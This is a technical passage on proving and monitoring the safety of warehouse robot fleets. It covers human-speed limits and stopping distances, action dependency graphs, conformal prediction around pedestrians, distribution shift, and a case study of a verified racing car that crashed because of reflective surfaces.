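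Better proposals don't always lead to better results, because the checker makes the final choice. *GuardPIBT* (2026) makes this point about learned planners that use PIBT, and trains the network on the moves that result after the check instead of on the network's preferences alone. An operator can look for a mismatch by recording how often the checker overrides the network, for example how often the repair routine is used in the MIT and Symbotic planner. A sudden rise in this rate could also be an early sign that the warehouse no longer resembles the one in training.

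## Modelling people, delays and sensor errors

A checker can keep robots from colliding with each other, but its proof depends on how the model describes everything outside the planner's control. The term *e* in the formula *s′* = *F*(*s*, π(*s*), *e*) represents these factors. It might be a person's next step, a slipping wheel or a laser reading that is 5 centimetres too long. The modeller has to decide which values *e* can take, and the three main approaches give different guarantees.

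| Model | What it assumes | What a proof then guarantees | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Speeds, delays and errors never exceed stated values | No violation in any run | Contact between robots and people |
| Order | Every move finishes eventually, however late | No collision or deadlock while the robots carry out a plan | Traffic between robots |
| Probabilities | Stated or measured frequencies still apply | Violations are no more likely than a stated figure | Delivery times and forecasts of where people will walk |

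### Limits on how fast people move

Suppose a robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It covers 0.6 metres before it starts to brake and 1 metre while braking, so it needs 1.6 metres and 1.3 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.08 metres in that time, so the robot must start reacting when the two are 3.68 metres apart. If the person runs at 3 metres per second, the distance is 5.5 metres.

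In general, for a robot with speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking *a*, and a person with speed *w*, the distance is

*D* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *w*(*t* + *v*/*a*)

As long as the limits are correct, the robot has always stopped by the time a person reaches it. The person's reasons for moving don't matter, so the guarantee covers someone who is distracted or steps out on purpose. The person can still walk into the stopped robot, which the no-contact property allows. Akintunde and colleagues treat the slippery grid described earlier the same way, requiring a safety property to hold wherever the robot might slide.

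The same limit determines how fast the robot can drive. The table gives the highest safe speed for a robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second. The clear distance is the distance to the nearest person, or to the nearest corner that could hide one.

| Clear distance | If people move at up to 1.6 m/s | If people move at up to 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 3.68 m | 2 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
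| 2 m | 1.1 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.43 m/s | 0.06 m/s |

A robot that always has a blind corner 2 metres ahead takes 18 seconds to travel 20 metres under the first limit and 35 seconds under the second. Allowing for runners therefore almost doubles the trip time, even if nobody ever runs. A proof that assumes the lower limit on people's speed does not cover cases where someone runs. A site can justify that limit with a rule against running, but someone has to enforce the rule, and the robots' scanners should record any breach.

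If the assumed limit on a person's speed is high enough, the robot can't move at all. At a limit of 3 metres per second, a person could cover 0.9 metres in the 0.3 seconds before the robot begins to brake. A worker sorting boxes 0.8 metres from the robot's path would therefore stop it for as long as the work took.

Planning further ahead makes this worse. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second could be anywhere within 8 metres after five seconds. A planner that must avoid that whole area for the next five seconds will often find no path through an aisle. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) call this the robot freezing problem in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*. Requiring only that the robot can always stop in time is less restrictive, and still allows it to move at about 1.7 metres per second when a person is 3 metres away. As with the fleet that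 never moves, only checking a progress property would reveal that the limits are too wide.

### Limits on sensor errors

As in the earlier rule about laser readings, the robot needs extra distance equal to the largest possible reading error. Delays add more distance because both the robot and the person keep moving. If the scanner takes ten readings a second and may miss a person twice in a row, the robot can react 0.2 seconds late, which adds 0.72 metres and raises the total from 3.68 to 4.4 metres. Weaker braking has a larger effect. If a wet floor or a heavy load halves the robot's deceleration, the distance rises from 3.68 to 6.28 metres.

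Some sensor errors have no useful maximum, such as the distance error when a laser passes through a glass door. A camera system that fails to recognise a crouching person gives no position at all. The model can allow for a certain number of missed detections in a row, but someone has to show that the number is never exceeded. For certified scanners, engineers instead rely on a failure rate, which a performance level specifies.

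### Fixing the order instead of the time

Limits work less well for delays within a fleet. Planners can produce *k*-robust plans, which avoid collisions as long as no robot is more than *k* steps late. In *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues (2025) point out that these plans are less efficient, and that the guarantee no longer holds once one robot is *k* + 1 steps late. Cao (2026), in *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution*, considers time margins generally inadequate for crashes and very long delays.

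*Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses* (Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues, 2019), from the University of Southern California and Amazon Robotics, describes a method that keeps the order of events in a plan but discards their timing. Suppose that robot A should leave a crossing at step 4 and robot B should enter it at step 5. If A is ten steps late and B keeps to the schedule, they collide. The method only requires B to enter after A has left, so when A leaves at step 14, B can enter safely at step 15.

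The rules for a whole plan form an action dependency graph. Each node is one action of one robot, such as a turn or a move to the next cell. An arrow from one action to another means that the first must finish before the second starts. Arrows connect each robot's successive actions. If the plan has one robot leave a cell and another enter it at the same step or later, an arrow also runs from the first robot's move out to the second robot's move in. Robots report each action they finish, and a central program releases an action only after other robots have finished all of their actions that it depends on.

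This rules out collisions because a robot enters a cell only after the previous robot has completely left it, however long that takes. It also rules out deadlock if the arrows form no closed loop, because there is then always an unfinished action that isn't waiting for any other. That action can start, and we assume it eventually finishes, so the remaining actions can follow in the same way until the plan is complete.

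Four robots that all move forward around a square at once create a loop, since each has to wait for the one ahead. The program can detect the loop and reject the plan, or the planner can avoid such loops by never sending a robot into a cell that another robot occupied one step earlier. *CREST* (2026) explains that the step number then increases along every arrow, so no chain of arrows can return to its start. The PIBT check in the previous section allows four robots to move around a square together, so plans that pass it would need screening for loops before robots could carry them out this way.

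Hönig and colleagues' proof doesn't require precise timing, but it assumes that each robot stays close to its path, eventually finishes every action and reports its position correctly. A lost report only makes other robots wait, but a false one can cause a collision. If a robot's position estimate is wrong and it reports leaving a cell it still occupies, the next robot can enter. The graph therefore removes the assumption that robots cross within one step, but the proof still depends on accurate positions.

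The alternative is lockstep, where every robot waits until all the others have finished the current step. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) notes that the whole fleet then moves at the pace of its slowest robot. In an Amazon simulator with 50 robots and eight picking stations, Hönig and colleagues kept the stations busy 24 percent of the time with the graph and 9 percent in lockstep. Finding a new plan took 15 seconds on average, but the robots kept carrying out actions already committed from the old one and never ran out of work. The researchers also ran 12 robots together, six of them physical, and deliberately slowed one down. No robots collided in either experiment.

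*From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* describes methods of this kind as the most widely adopted in real deployments, and *Which MAPF Model Works Best for Automated Warehousing?* argues that the graph is as robust as the reservation tables that many warehouses use. Cao extends the idea to fleets that mix forklifts with smaller robots by adding an arrow wherever the areas swept by two motions overlap. CGAR's swept volumes tolerate late robots for a similar reason.

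The graph ensures that robots complete the plan they have, not that the plan delivers anything.

### When a robot breaks down

If a robot stops for good, the assumption that every action finishes is false. Robots still don't collide, because no other robot enters the broken robot's cell. But all actions that depend, directly or indirectly, on its unfinished actions will never start. Zahrádka and colleagues note that even a single delay can cascade through an entire fleet in extreme cases.

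When one robot stops unexpectedly, it can be worse for the others to carry on than to wait. *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding* (Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two robots and a two-turn plan. The first robot's goal is a cell that the second must pass through to reach its own goal. If the second robot pauses for one turn and the first carries on, the first parks in that cell and blocks the second permanently. A dependency graph would have made the first robot wait.

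Recovering lost time is also hard. Fioravantes and colleagues prove that, after a single one-turn pause, it is NP-hard to decide whether a fleet can still finish on schedule just by making other robots wait. Accepting a small delay is much easier. Under their main protocol, robots give way to any robot that is running late, and *k* one-turn pauses delay the finish by at most *k* turns. This bound covers robots that pause and resume, but not those that need towing away.

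If a robot breaks down permanently, the planner has to treat it as an obstacle and find new routes. Hönig and colleagues' system already handles fallen items this way. A robot that detects one stops, cancels its remaining actions and alerts the planner. But if the broken robot blocks the only entrance to an aisle, there is no route through until someone removes it, so a proof that deliveries will be completed still needs the earlier assumption that every blocked cell becomes free again.

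For shorter delays, a program can change the order in which robots pass a crossing, as in *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020), or plan new routes. Since planning takes time, *Should I Replan?* (2026) tries to predict when replanning is worthwhile. A neural network could reasonably make this prediction, because a wrong prediction would waste time but not cause a collision, as long as the robots also use a dependency graph to carry out the new plan.

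### Probabilities and a blocked aisle

Worst-case limits can be too pessimistic for questions about deliveries. In the worst case, an aisle might stay blocked forever, but a manager would rather know how likely an order is to arrive on time.

Manganaris and colleagues describe model checking as a method that explores every possible run of a finite model and either confirms a property or returns a counterexample. Probabilistic model checking also gives each transition a probability and calculates the probability that the property holds.

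Suppose a robot finds its aisle blocked and has five minutes to deliver. Each minute, the blockage clears with probability 0.5, after which the robot needs one minute to drive through. A detour takes four minutes, but with probability 0.1 it is blocked too and the robot misses its deadline.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Probability of delivering in time |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the detour at once | 1 − 0.1 | 0.9 |
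| Waits until the aisle clears | 1 − 0.5<sup>4</sup> | 0.9375 |
| Waits one minute, then takes the detour if necessary | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.95 |

A model checker can find the third option by working backwards from the deadline and choosing the better action at each minute. If the planner is already fixed, it calculates that planner's probability of meeting the deadline. The result could prove a property such as "the robot delivers within five minutes with probability at least 0.94".

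The accuracy of the answer depends on the probabilities. If the blockage has a 0.3 probability of clearing each minute, the third option succeeds 93 percent of the time, compared with only 76 percent for waiting alone. An engineer who knows only that this probability is between 0.3 and 0.5 can still claim that the third option succeeds at least 93 percent of the time. That claim combines a limit on the probability of clearing with a probability of success.

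The example also assumes that each minute is independent of the last. A pallet abandoned at the end of a shift doesn't have a 0.5 probability of clearing in the next minute, even if the average blockage does.

A planner that fails verification when every possible outcome counts may pass when outcomes are weighted by probability. In the slippery-grid example of Akintunde and colleagues, each move has three possible results, and one bad sequence of ten moves refutes a safety property. If the three results were equally likely, that sequence would have a probability of one in 59,049, so a property that tolerates one failure in 10,000 could still be true. But adding probabilities doesn't reduce the number of joint states, so probabilistic verification is practical for one robot and a few aisles rather than for the 100-robot fleet.

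### Conformal prediction for pedestrians

Conformal prediction measures how wrong a forecasting program has been about where people will move, then draws a region of matching size around each new forecast. It doesn't require the probability of every path a person might take, which nobody can write down. It works with any forecaster, including a neural network.

Suppose an engineer has *k* recordings of people walking, none of which the forecaster trained on. For each one, the engineer measures the distance between the forecast and true positions at some future step, then sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the *k* + 1 places in the ranking. To keep the chance of a miss at or below *δ*, the region's radius must therefore be the *p*th smallest error, where

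*p* = (*k* + 1)(1 − *δ*), rounded up

If *p* is larger than *k*, there are too few recordings and the radius is infinite.

A planner needs the regions to be right at every step of the forecast. To ensure this, Lindemann and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability equally among the steps. For 20 steps at 95 percent overall, each step may fail with probability 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The radius is finite only if (*k* + 1) × 0.9975 ≤ *k*, where *k* is the number of recordings, so at least 399 are needed. With exactly 399, the radius at each step is the largest error recorded, so one unusual person can determine it. The recordings must also be separate runs, so thousands of video frames from one afternoon don't count as thousands of recordings.

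Lindemann and colleagues tested this on simulated scenes with three pedestrians, forecasting 20 steps (2.5 seconds) ahead. They used 2,000 calibration runs, which makes the radius the fifth-largest error. In 498 of 500 new runs (99.6 percent), the pedestrians stayed inside the regions at every step. The target was 95 percent, so the regions were larger than necessary. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) avoids the division by giving each run a single score, its largest weighted error over all steps. At 95 percent, this needs only 19 calibration runs, plus separate data for choosing the weights.

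The planner then keeps the robot at least the required safety distance plus the radius away from each forecast position. Lindemann and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe for the whole trip with probability at least 95 percent, if the planner finds a feasible path at every step. In a driving simulator, their car kept its distance in 99 of 100 runs. The theorem does not directly cover these runs, because they softened the distance requirement so that the planner always had a solution, and calibrated for only half the steps in the drive.

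A 95 percent guarantee is also weak by the standards of machine safety. In a warehouse with 1,000 encounters a day, it allows 50 in which a person leaves the predicted region, though most of these wouldn't end in a collision. Reducing the rate from 5 percent to one in a million with the same 20-step method would take about 20 million recordings. Conformal prediction is therefore better suited to helping robots pass people smoothly than to replacing the scanner and brakes.

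Large regions can also freeze a robot. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) lets the planner treat the regions as preferences, then checks the resulting path strictly before the robot moves. If the path fails, the program checks a short list of alternatives, such as slowing down or turning while braking, and finally an ordinary stop. It records any moment when none of these passes.

The program also adjusts the radius as the robot runs, increasing it after a forecast misses and reducing it when forecasts are accurate. This guarantees a limit on the long-run average share of steps at which the robot is too close to someone. That share is at most *δ*, plus a correction that shrinks over time, plus the share of steps at which the sensors missed a person or no action passed the check.

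Because those last two items are counted separately, the theorem guarantees little in a crowd where either happens often. The correction can also shrink slowly. With a tuning constant of 1, it is still about 11 percentage points after a million steps. Because the guarantee is for an average, failures can still cluster, for example in the busiest hour of the day.

### When people react to the robot

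Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't change how people walk, but in a warehouse they clearly do. People step aside for a fast robot, and may learn to walk in front of one that always stops. Recordings made around a slow robot then no longer represent behaviour around a fast one, so the ranking argument fails.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The size of the region meant to contain a person's path affects how the robot drives, which affects how the person moves, which in turn affects how large the region should be. The paper simulates a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a forecaster that ignores this reaction. The regions should have contained the pedestrian's path in 90 percent of runs, but when they were calibrated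 only once, at the start, they did so in almost none. Leaving the region doesn't necessarily mean being hit, since this pedestrian was moving away from the car, but the guarantee relied on the pedestrian staying inside.

Their remedy is to change the robot's behaviour gradually, collect new data after each change and add a margin for the reaction to the next one. If *r* is the current radius, *q* the radius that the new data supports and *κ* a limit on how strongly a change in radius affects other people's movements, the next radius when *q* is smaller than *r* is

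*r′* = (*q* + *κr*)/(1 + *κ*)

In a second study, with drones, the radius started at 8 metres. The data supported 1.31 metres and *κ* was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 metres. After five rounds, it was about 1 metre. In both studies, the regions maintained their guaranteed coverage while the robot became more efficient.

This is the strongest answer so far to the problem of people's reactions, but it requires a safe starting radius and a correct value for *κ*. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest ways to estimate the underlying constants from data, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of those estimates. Each round also took 200 runs in the drone study and 1,000 in the pedestrian study, which would be slow to collect around real workers. Assuming a maximum walking speed avoids these requirements, because it covers people however they react.

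Other researchers use the same tools to train better planners without claiming a guarantee. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a learned planner an estimate of the uncertainty in each forecast. The planner reached its goal in 96.93 percent of trials under familiar conditions. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) notes that many planners learn in simulations where pedestrians ignore the robot, which makes the planners safe but overcautious. Its method estimates how strongly people are reacting to the robot and adjusts the robot's behaviour accordingly.

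### What operating records can show

Once a fleet is running, its operating record provides evidence that doesn't depend on a model of people or delays. The sampling formula used earlier for unsafe inputs also applies to hours of operation, if the hours are independent. After *N* hours without a failure, an operator can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*N* per hour, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

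To show a failure rate below one in a million per robot-hour, the weak end of performance level *d*, the operator needs 3 million robot-hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots running 20 hours a day would take 150 days to reach that total, and the 100 robots in the running example would take more than four years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Cao reports a three-day warehouse deployment without collisions. If it had involved 100 robots working around the clock, it would show only that the collision rate was below one per 2,400 robot-hours.

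The hours are valid only if nothing relevant changes during those 150 days. A new version of the planner restarts the count, as would an upgrade like the one described in Dent's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* (2026). A supplier that updates its software every month could never collect enough hours on one version, even with a fleet of 1,000 robots.

The calculation also treats every robot-hour as a separate trial, but robots in one building share software, a map, a floor and often a central planner. A fault in any of these can affect every robot at once. If a certain kind of day would make the whole fleet fail, 150 good days count as 150 trials, not 3 million. The 95 percent upper bound on the chance of such a day is then 3/150, or 2 percent.

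Weaker dependence also loosens the bound. A common correction in statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With 1,000 robots and a correlation of only 0.01 between robots in the same hour, 3 million robot-hours count as about 273,000 independent ones, so the bound is 11 times weaker. Consecutive days are also alike, and a record from January to May contains no Christmas rush, however many robots contributed to it.

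## Checking whether a proof survives changed conditions

An operating record from January to May is weak evidence about how a robot will perform in the Christmas rush, because the record depends on how often each situation came up. A proof about every input in a region doesn't depend on those frequencies, so a change in them doesn't weaken it. But the proof applies only while the environment model is accurate, and a new floor surface or a moved shelf can make the model wrong.

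### Verified domain and training distribution

The verified domain can differ from the training distribution. For example, the two-input network from earlier sets a robot's speed from its load and its distance to an obstacle. The proof showed that the speed never exceeds 1.05 metres per second for loads from 0 to 0.3 and distances from 0.5 to 1 metre. Suppose that only one training example in 10,000 had a load above 0.2. The proof still covers a load of 0.3, because the calculation bounds the speed for every input in the region, however rare that input was in training.

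If half the training examples had an obstacle 2 metres away, that situation would be familiar but still outside the verified domain. An unloaded robot at that distance drives at 2 metres per second, almost twice the limit. Whether an input resembles the training data therefore does not determine whether the proof covers it.

Manganaris and colleagues list poor performance outside the training distribution among the best-known weaknesses of learned robot controllers, so proofs are especially useful for rare inputs. But a proof guarantees only the stated property. A network proven to keep to a speed limit throughout a region of inputs might still stop for no reason on a rare input in that region.

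What a proof needs from the real warehouse can be written as a formula. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish a guarantee *Ĝ* about the model from a guarantee *G* about the real system. An assumption *A* connects the two:

(the model satisfies *Ĝ*) ∧ (*A* is true of the model and the warehouse) ⇒ (the warehouse satisfies *G*)

If *A* is false, *Ĝ* is still a theorem about the model, but it doesn't establish whether the robots in the warehouse are safe. Li and colleagues also require that an assumption could turn out to be false, which excludes statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably".

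### How much a statistical guarantee can lose

A statistical guarantee, such as the 95 percent regions that conformal prediction computes around pedestrians, relies on new situations following the same distribution as the recordings. If the distribution changes slightly, the guarantee weakens by a limited amount.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Let *P* be the distribution of the calibration recordings, *Q* the distribution of new runs, *ρ* the distance between them, and *E* the event that pedestrians stay inside the regions. Then

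*Q*(*E*) ≥ *P*(*E*) − *ρ*

*Q*(*E*) ≥ 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 if *ρ* is 0.1

The first line is the definition of the distance. The regions depend on which recordings the engineer happened to collect, but the inequality is true for every set of recordings, so it is also true on average.

The loss can be almost that large. Suppose one encounter in ten is now with someone on a scooter, and scooters always leave the predicted region. Coverage then falls to 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent.

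*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves the same bound for a different use of conformal prediction. It also adds a version that applies to a single calibration set rather than to the average over all of them. With 2,000 calibration runs and 99 percent confidence, that version lowers the bound by another 3.6 percentage points, to 81.4 percent.

Because the loss is added to the failure probability, a small shift weakens the strongest guarantees most. A distance of 0.001 barely affects a 95 percent guarantee, but it can raise a failure probability of one in a million to about one in a thousand.

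The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose 10 percent of encounters normally happen in crowded aisles, rising to 30 percent in a demand peak, and people otherwise walk as before. The distance is then at most 0.2, so the bound guarantees only 75 percent coverage. If the regions succeed in 96 percent of uncrowded encounters and 86 percent of crowded ones, overall coverage falls only from 95 to 93 percent. An operator who keeps separate figures for crowded and uncrowded aisles can therefore claim much higher coverage than the bound guarantees.

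In practice, nobody knows *ρ*. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) derive the same bound but say that estimating the distance is impractical without knowing the probability densities. They instead compare the sizes of the forecast errors before and after the change, which requires only samples. Their main result limits the average loss over all coverage targets from 0 to 100 percent, so the loss at 95 percent could be larger.

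A warehouse operator can check pedestrian forecasts more simply, by counting how often new ones miss. The pedestrian's true position is known when the forecast period ends, after 2.5 seconds in the previous section's example. If misses become too common, the operator can recalibrate, which takes at least 399 new recordings with the 20-step method described earlier.

### Five changes in one warehouse

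How a change affects a proof depends on what the proof assumed. The table covers four kinds of evidence. "Rerun" means the same method could work again with new data, and "void" means the result no longer applies to the real warehouse until someone corrects the model or removes the cause.

| Change | Rule about one decision of a network | Closed-loop proof for one robot | Fleet proof based on a checker | Statistical guarantee |
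|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layout | Stands | Rerun with the new map | Reserved cells: stands. CGAR: rerun its map checks | Rerun with new recordings |
| More robots | Stands | Stands for fixed obstacles. Rerun if the model includes other robots | Reserved cells: stands. CGAR: rerun its map checks | Rerun with new recordings |
| Demand peak | Stands | Stands | Stands, but without a deadline | Weakens by up to *ρ* |
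| Reflective floor that corrupts laser readings | Stands for readings, void for true distances | Void | Stands if the robots' reported positions don't depend on the laser | Void if the sensors miss people |
| Retrained network | Rerun | Rerun | Stands | Rerun. The count of failure-free hours starts again |

**New layout.** The proof that robots never collide with each other still holds after the shelf from the first section falls and reduces the free cells from 819 to 815, because no step of the reserved-cells argument uses the number of cells. But if nobody updates the map, a robot can reserve a cell that contains the shelf, and then only the scanner and brakes can prevent contact. The shelf may also cut off a goal, which would make delivery there impossible for any planner.

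CGAR needs more parking positions than robots. The layout with 16 robots has 17 positions, so adding a seventeenth robot would make the start-up check fail until someone found an eighteenth position.

A fleet proof that allows any sequence of goals already covers demand peaks, including the busiest day of the year. Such a proof doesn't guarantee delivery within 310 steps, and deliveries are most likely to miss that limit during a peak. A peak can also break assumptions that seem unrelated to demand. For example, temporary staff may not know to keep out of the robot area. Forecasts need separate checks. *DEEPFLEET* mentions daily, weekly and seasonal cycles in Amazon's operations, but the test of its models covered only seven days, which is little evidence about a whole year.

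On a reflective floor, as with the glass door earlier, the network still satisfies the rule about short front readings, but the rule no longer protects the robot. The laser beam can bounce away and produce a long reading even when a wall is directly ahead. That reading is inside the verified region, so checking the range of the inputs would not reveal the problem.

A proof about a network applies only to one set of weights. Further training can remove a property that an earlier version had, as Amir and colleagues found with the Turtlebot networks. Checkers that never analyse the network avoid this problem, but verification-guided shielding doesn't because it relies on that analysis.

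### A verified racing car that crashed

An experiment with a small autonomous racing car showed the effect of a false sensor model. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer the car through hallways with right-angled turns, using only laser distance measurements. They then tried to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall, and drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions.

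One part of the model described how the car moves at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second. The other part used the car's position, its heading and the positions of the walls to calculate what each laser beam should read. The car started anywhere in a 20-centimetre range across the middle of the hallway and drove for seven seconds, which is 70 decisions at ten readings a second.

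The networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. The car's scanner has 1,081 beams, far too many for the verifier, Verisig, so the networks used 21, 41 or 61. The researchers trained 12 networks with 21 beams, half with a reinforcement learning algorithm called DDPG and half with TD3, a later version designed to make training more stable. Verisig proved the property for seven of the 12. With 41 beams, it almost finished verifying one network, leaving two of the 100 pieces of the starting range undecided after 24 hours, and with 61 beams it proved nothing.

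The verifier spent only about a tenth of its time on the network. It spent most of the rest on the car and the laser beams, because a small uncertainty about the car's heading can change which wall a beam hits, and the verifier has to follow each possibility separately.

Each of the 12 networks then drove the real car ten times with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with the hallway as it was. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall.

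| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, property proved (2 networks) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not proved (4 networks) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, property proved (5 networks) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not proved (1 network) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The networks with proofs crashed in six of 70 runs with the reflective surfaces covered and 23 of 70 with them uncovered. When a beam bounced off a reflective surface, the scanner registered no obstacle in that direction, so the network's input looked like an opening in the wall. Covering the surfaces removed most of these errors but not all. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), which uses the same car, also describes the reflected beams as apparent gaps, and treats the drop in accidents after covering the surfaces as confirmation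 that reflections were the cause.

None of these crashes refutes the proofs, which rest on the assumption that every beam returns the distance to the nearest wall. But the experiment is weak evidence that verification predicts safety. In the covered hallway, the networks without proofs did about as well as those with proofs, with 45 safe runs out of 50 for the first group and 64 out of 70 for the second, although Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the proofs were strongly correlated with safe behaviour there. In the unchanged hallway, the two DDPG networks with proofs did worse than the four without.

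The difficulty of obtaining a proof was somewhat more informative. The verifier analysed the starting range in pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, and used smaller pieces if that failed. All five TD3 networks with proofs passed at 0.5 centimetres, while the two DDPG networks with proofs needed pieces of 0.2 centimetres. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs smaller pieces may be more sensitive to small changes in its input. Proof difficulty isn't a reliable test either, since two of the DDPG networks that never passed had eight safe runs out of ten in the unchanged hallway.

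A better sensor model would have revealed the danger before anyone drove the car. When the researchers removed five random beams near the turn in simulation, four of the networks stayed safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83 percent of runs. Three of those four had been proved safe under the original model. Under a model that allowed five missing beams, each simulated crash would have been a counterexample. The researchers couldn't train a network that tolerated the missing beams, so the practical remedy was to change the hallway to fit the model by covering the surfaces.

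### When a fleet slows down but stays safe

When conditions change, a network that steers a robot directly can cause a crash, while a fleet with a sound checker usually has lower throughput instead. Most tests of learned fleet planners in new conditions measure only throughput or path length, so they provide no evidence about collisions.

In an October 2026 study, Choe trained two planners on small maps and moved them to larger ones without retraining. One was trained on rack and sortation layouts, and the other on random maps, street plans and pairs of areas joined by a narrow passage. The training maps had at most 160 robots, but the planners handled 10,000 on maps not used in training, with throughput close to or above that of the best competing method on each map.

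Crowding and unfamiliar kinds of layout caused much larger losses. On a 32 by 32 map with 819 free cells, like the one in the running example, the fleet reached 9.77 goals per step with 600 robots, 7.67 with 700 and 3.97 with 800. At 800, robots fill 98 percent of the free cells. A rival planner trained on that map with 400 robots still reached 6.39 goals per step with 800.

Choe's explanation is that robots competing for the same cells form linked groups, and the planner has a fixed amount of computation for resolving conflicts within each group. The largest group averaged about four robots in training and 521 in the test with 800 robots. Giving the planner more computation and giving robots a second choice when their moves were cancelled raised throughput in that test to 5.58.

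The table shows what happened with 10,000 robots when a planner moved to the other kind of layout.

| Trained on | Warehouse | Berlin street map | Paris street map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack and sortation layouts | 42.31 | 7.22 | 10.68 |
| Random maps, streets and narrow passages | 38.75 | 32.98 | 32.97 |
| Both | 41.64 | 31.77 | 29.19 |

A planner trained on a warehouse layout lost more than three quarters of its expected throughput on the Berlin map, measured in goals per step. A planner trained on the Berlin map lost only about 8 percent in the warehouse. Training on both kinds of layout avoided the worst losses.

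Average throughput can also hide robots that complete no tasks. On the Berlin map, even with the planner trained for such layouts, 0.63 percent of robots (about 63 out of 10,000) completed no task in 2,500 steps. Most of them kept moving without reaching their goals, so a monitor that detected only stationary robots would miss them. On the warehouse map, every robot completed at least six tasks.

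Robots could not collide in any of these runs, because the simulator cancels conflicting moves. If a checker that had been proved correct did the same job in a real fleet, its proof would hold for 800 robots as well as for 100. The stuck robots are a failure of progress rather than safety. A fallback such as CGAR's would eventually free them, although it might take hours.

In the same study, Choe found a far more extreme failure in RAILGUN, a learned planner whose developers had reported experiments with up to 256 robots. With 10,000 robots, it completed at most 0.01 tasks per step. The network receives each robot's number and its raw remaining distance, so both inputs went far beyond the values it had trained on. Rescaling them raised throughput to between 1.2 and 5.6 tasks per step, still far below the 33 to 54 that Choe's planners reached on the same maps. This suggests that the size of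 the inputs was only part of the cause. A program that compared each input with its range in training would at least have flagged both before any robot moved.

Some evidence about moving to real warehouse layouts is more encouraging. *An empirical evaluation of learning-based multi-agent path finding algorithms in warehouse environments* (Giuffrida, Basilico and Amigoni, 2025) notes that researchers usually train and test learned planners on random maps. In its warehouse tests, some learned planners produced paths nearly as good as those of conventional search, with little computing effort. This result is a reason to consider such planners for a new building, but it does not prove that they will avoid collisions or deadlock there.

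### Selecting networks that generalise

Verification can also help to choose a network for conditions it wasn't trained on. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that independently trained networks tend to agree on good decisions but not on bad ones. If several such networks agree on every input in a new region, their decisions there are probably good.

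Their method works as follows:

1. Train several networks on the same task, with different random starting points, and keep those that do well under training conditions.
2. Define the new region, for example a longer track or a heavier load.
3. For each pair of networks, use a verifier to find the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in the region. The verifier checks whether a difference of a given size is possible, and a binary search narrows down the answer.
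4. Average these differences for each network and remove the quarter of the networks that disagree most with the rest.
5. Repeat the averaging and removal until the remaining networks have similar scores.

In one test, 16 networks had learned to balance a pole on a cart near the centre of a short platform, which extended 2.4 units to either side. The new region extended the platform to 10 units on either side. Only five networks did well in 20,000 trials on a long, shifted platform. The method kept three networks, all from those five.

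In another test, the networks controlled how fast a computer sends data over the internet. The initial sending rate was at most 1.5 times the link's capacity in training and up to eight times in the new region. Nine of the 16 networks did badly there. The method removed all nine and ended with the single best network.

The verifier covers every input in the region, so the scores don't depend on guessing which new situations will be common. When the researchers tested the internet controllers with other distributions over the same region, the removed networks again did badly. Replacing the verifier with a faster search often led to poor choices, because the search missed the largest disagreements.

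But the verifier proves only that the networks agree, and they can all be wrong. If every network was trained in a simulator where laser beams always return, they may all treat a missing beam as open space and steer the robot into a wall. The method is therefore best for shortlisting retrained networks before the operator verifies their safety properties. It would also need testing for warehouse use, since none of its experiments involved a robot fleet or laser navigation.

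### Monitoring assumptions and responding to a breach

The earlier list of assumptions named a guarantor for each one and a way to notice a breach. During operation, each assumption also needs a response that someone has decided in advance. For the running example, the responses might be these:

| Breach | Immediate response | Before normal operation resumes |
|---|---|---|
| A robot has not finished crossing into the next cell when the step ends | Keep both cells reserved, so other robots wait | Confirm the robot's position |
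| A laser reading is longer than the map allows | Stop the robot and close the area to laser-guided robots | Cover or clean the surface, or correct the map and rerun affected proofs |
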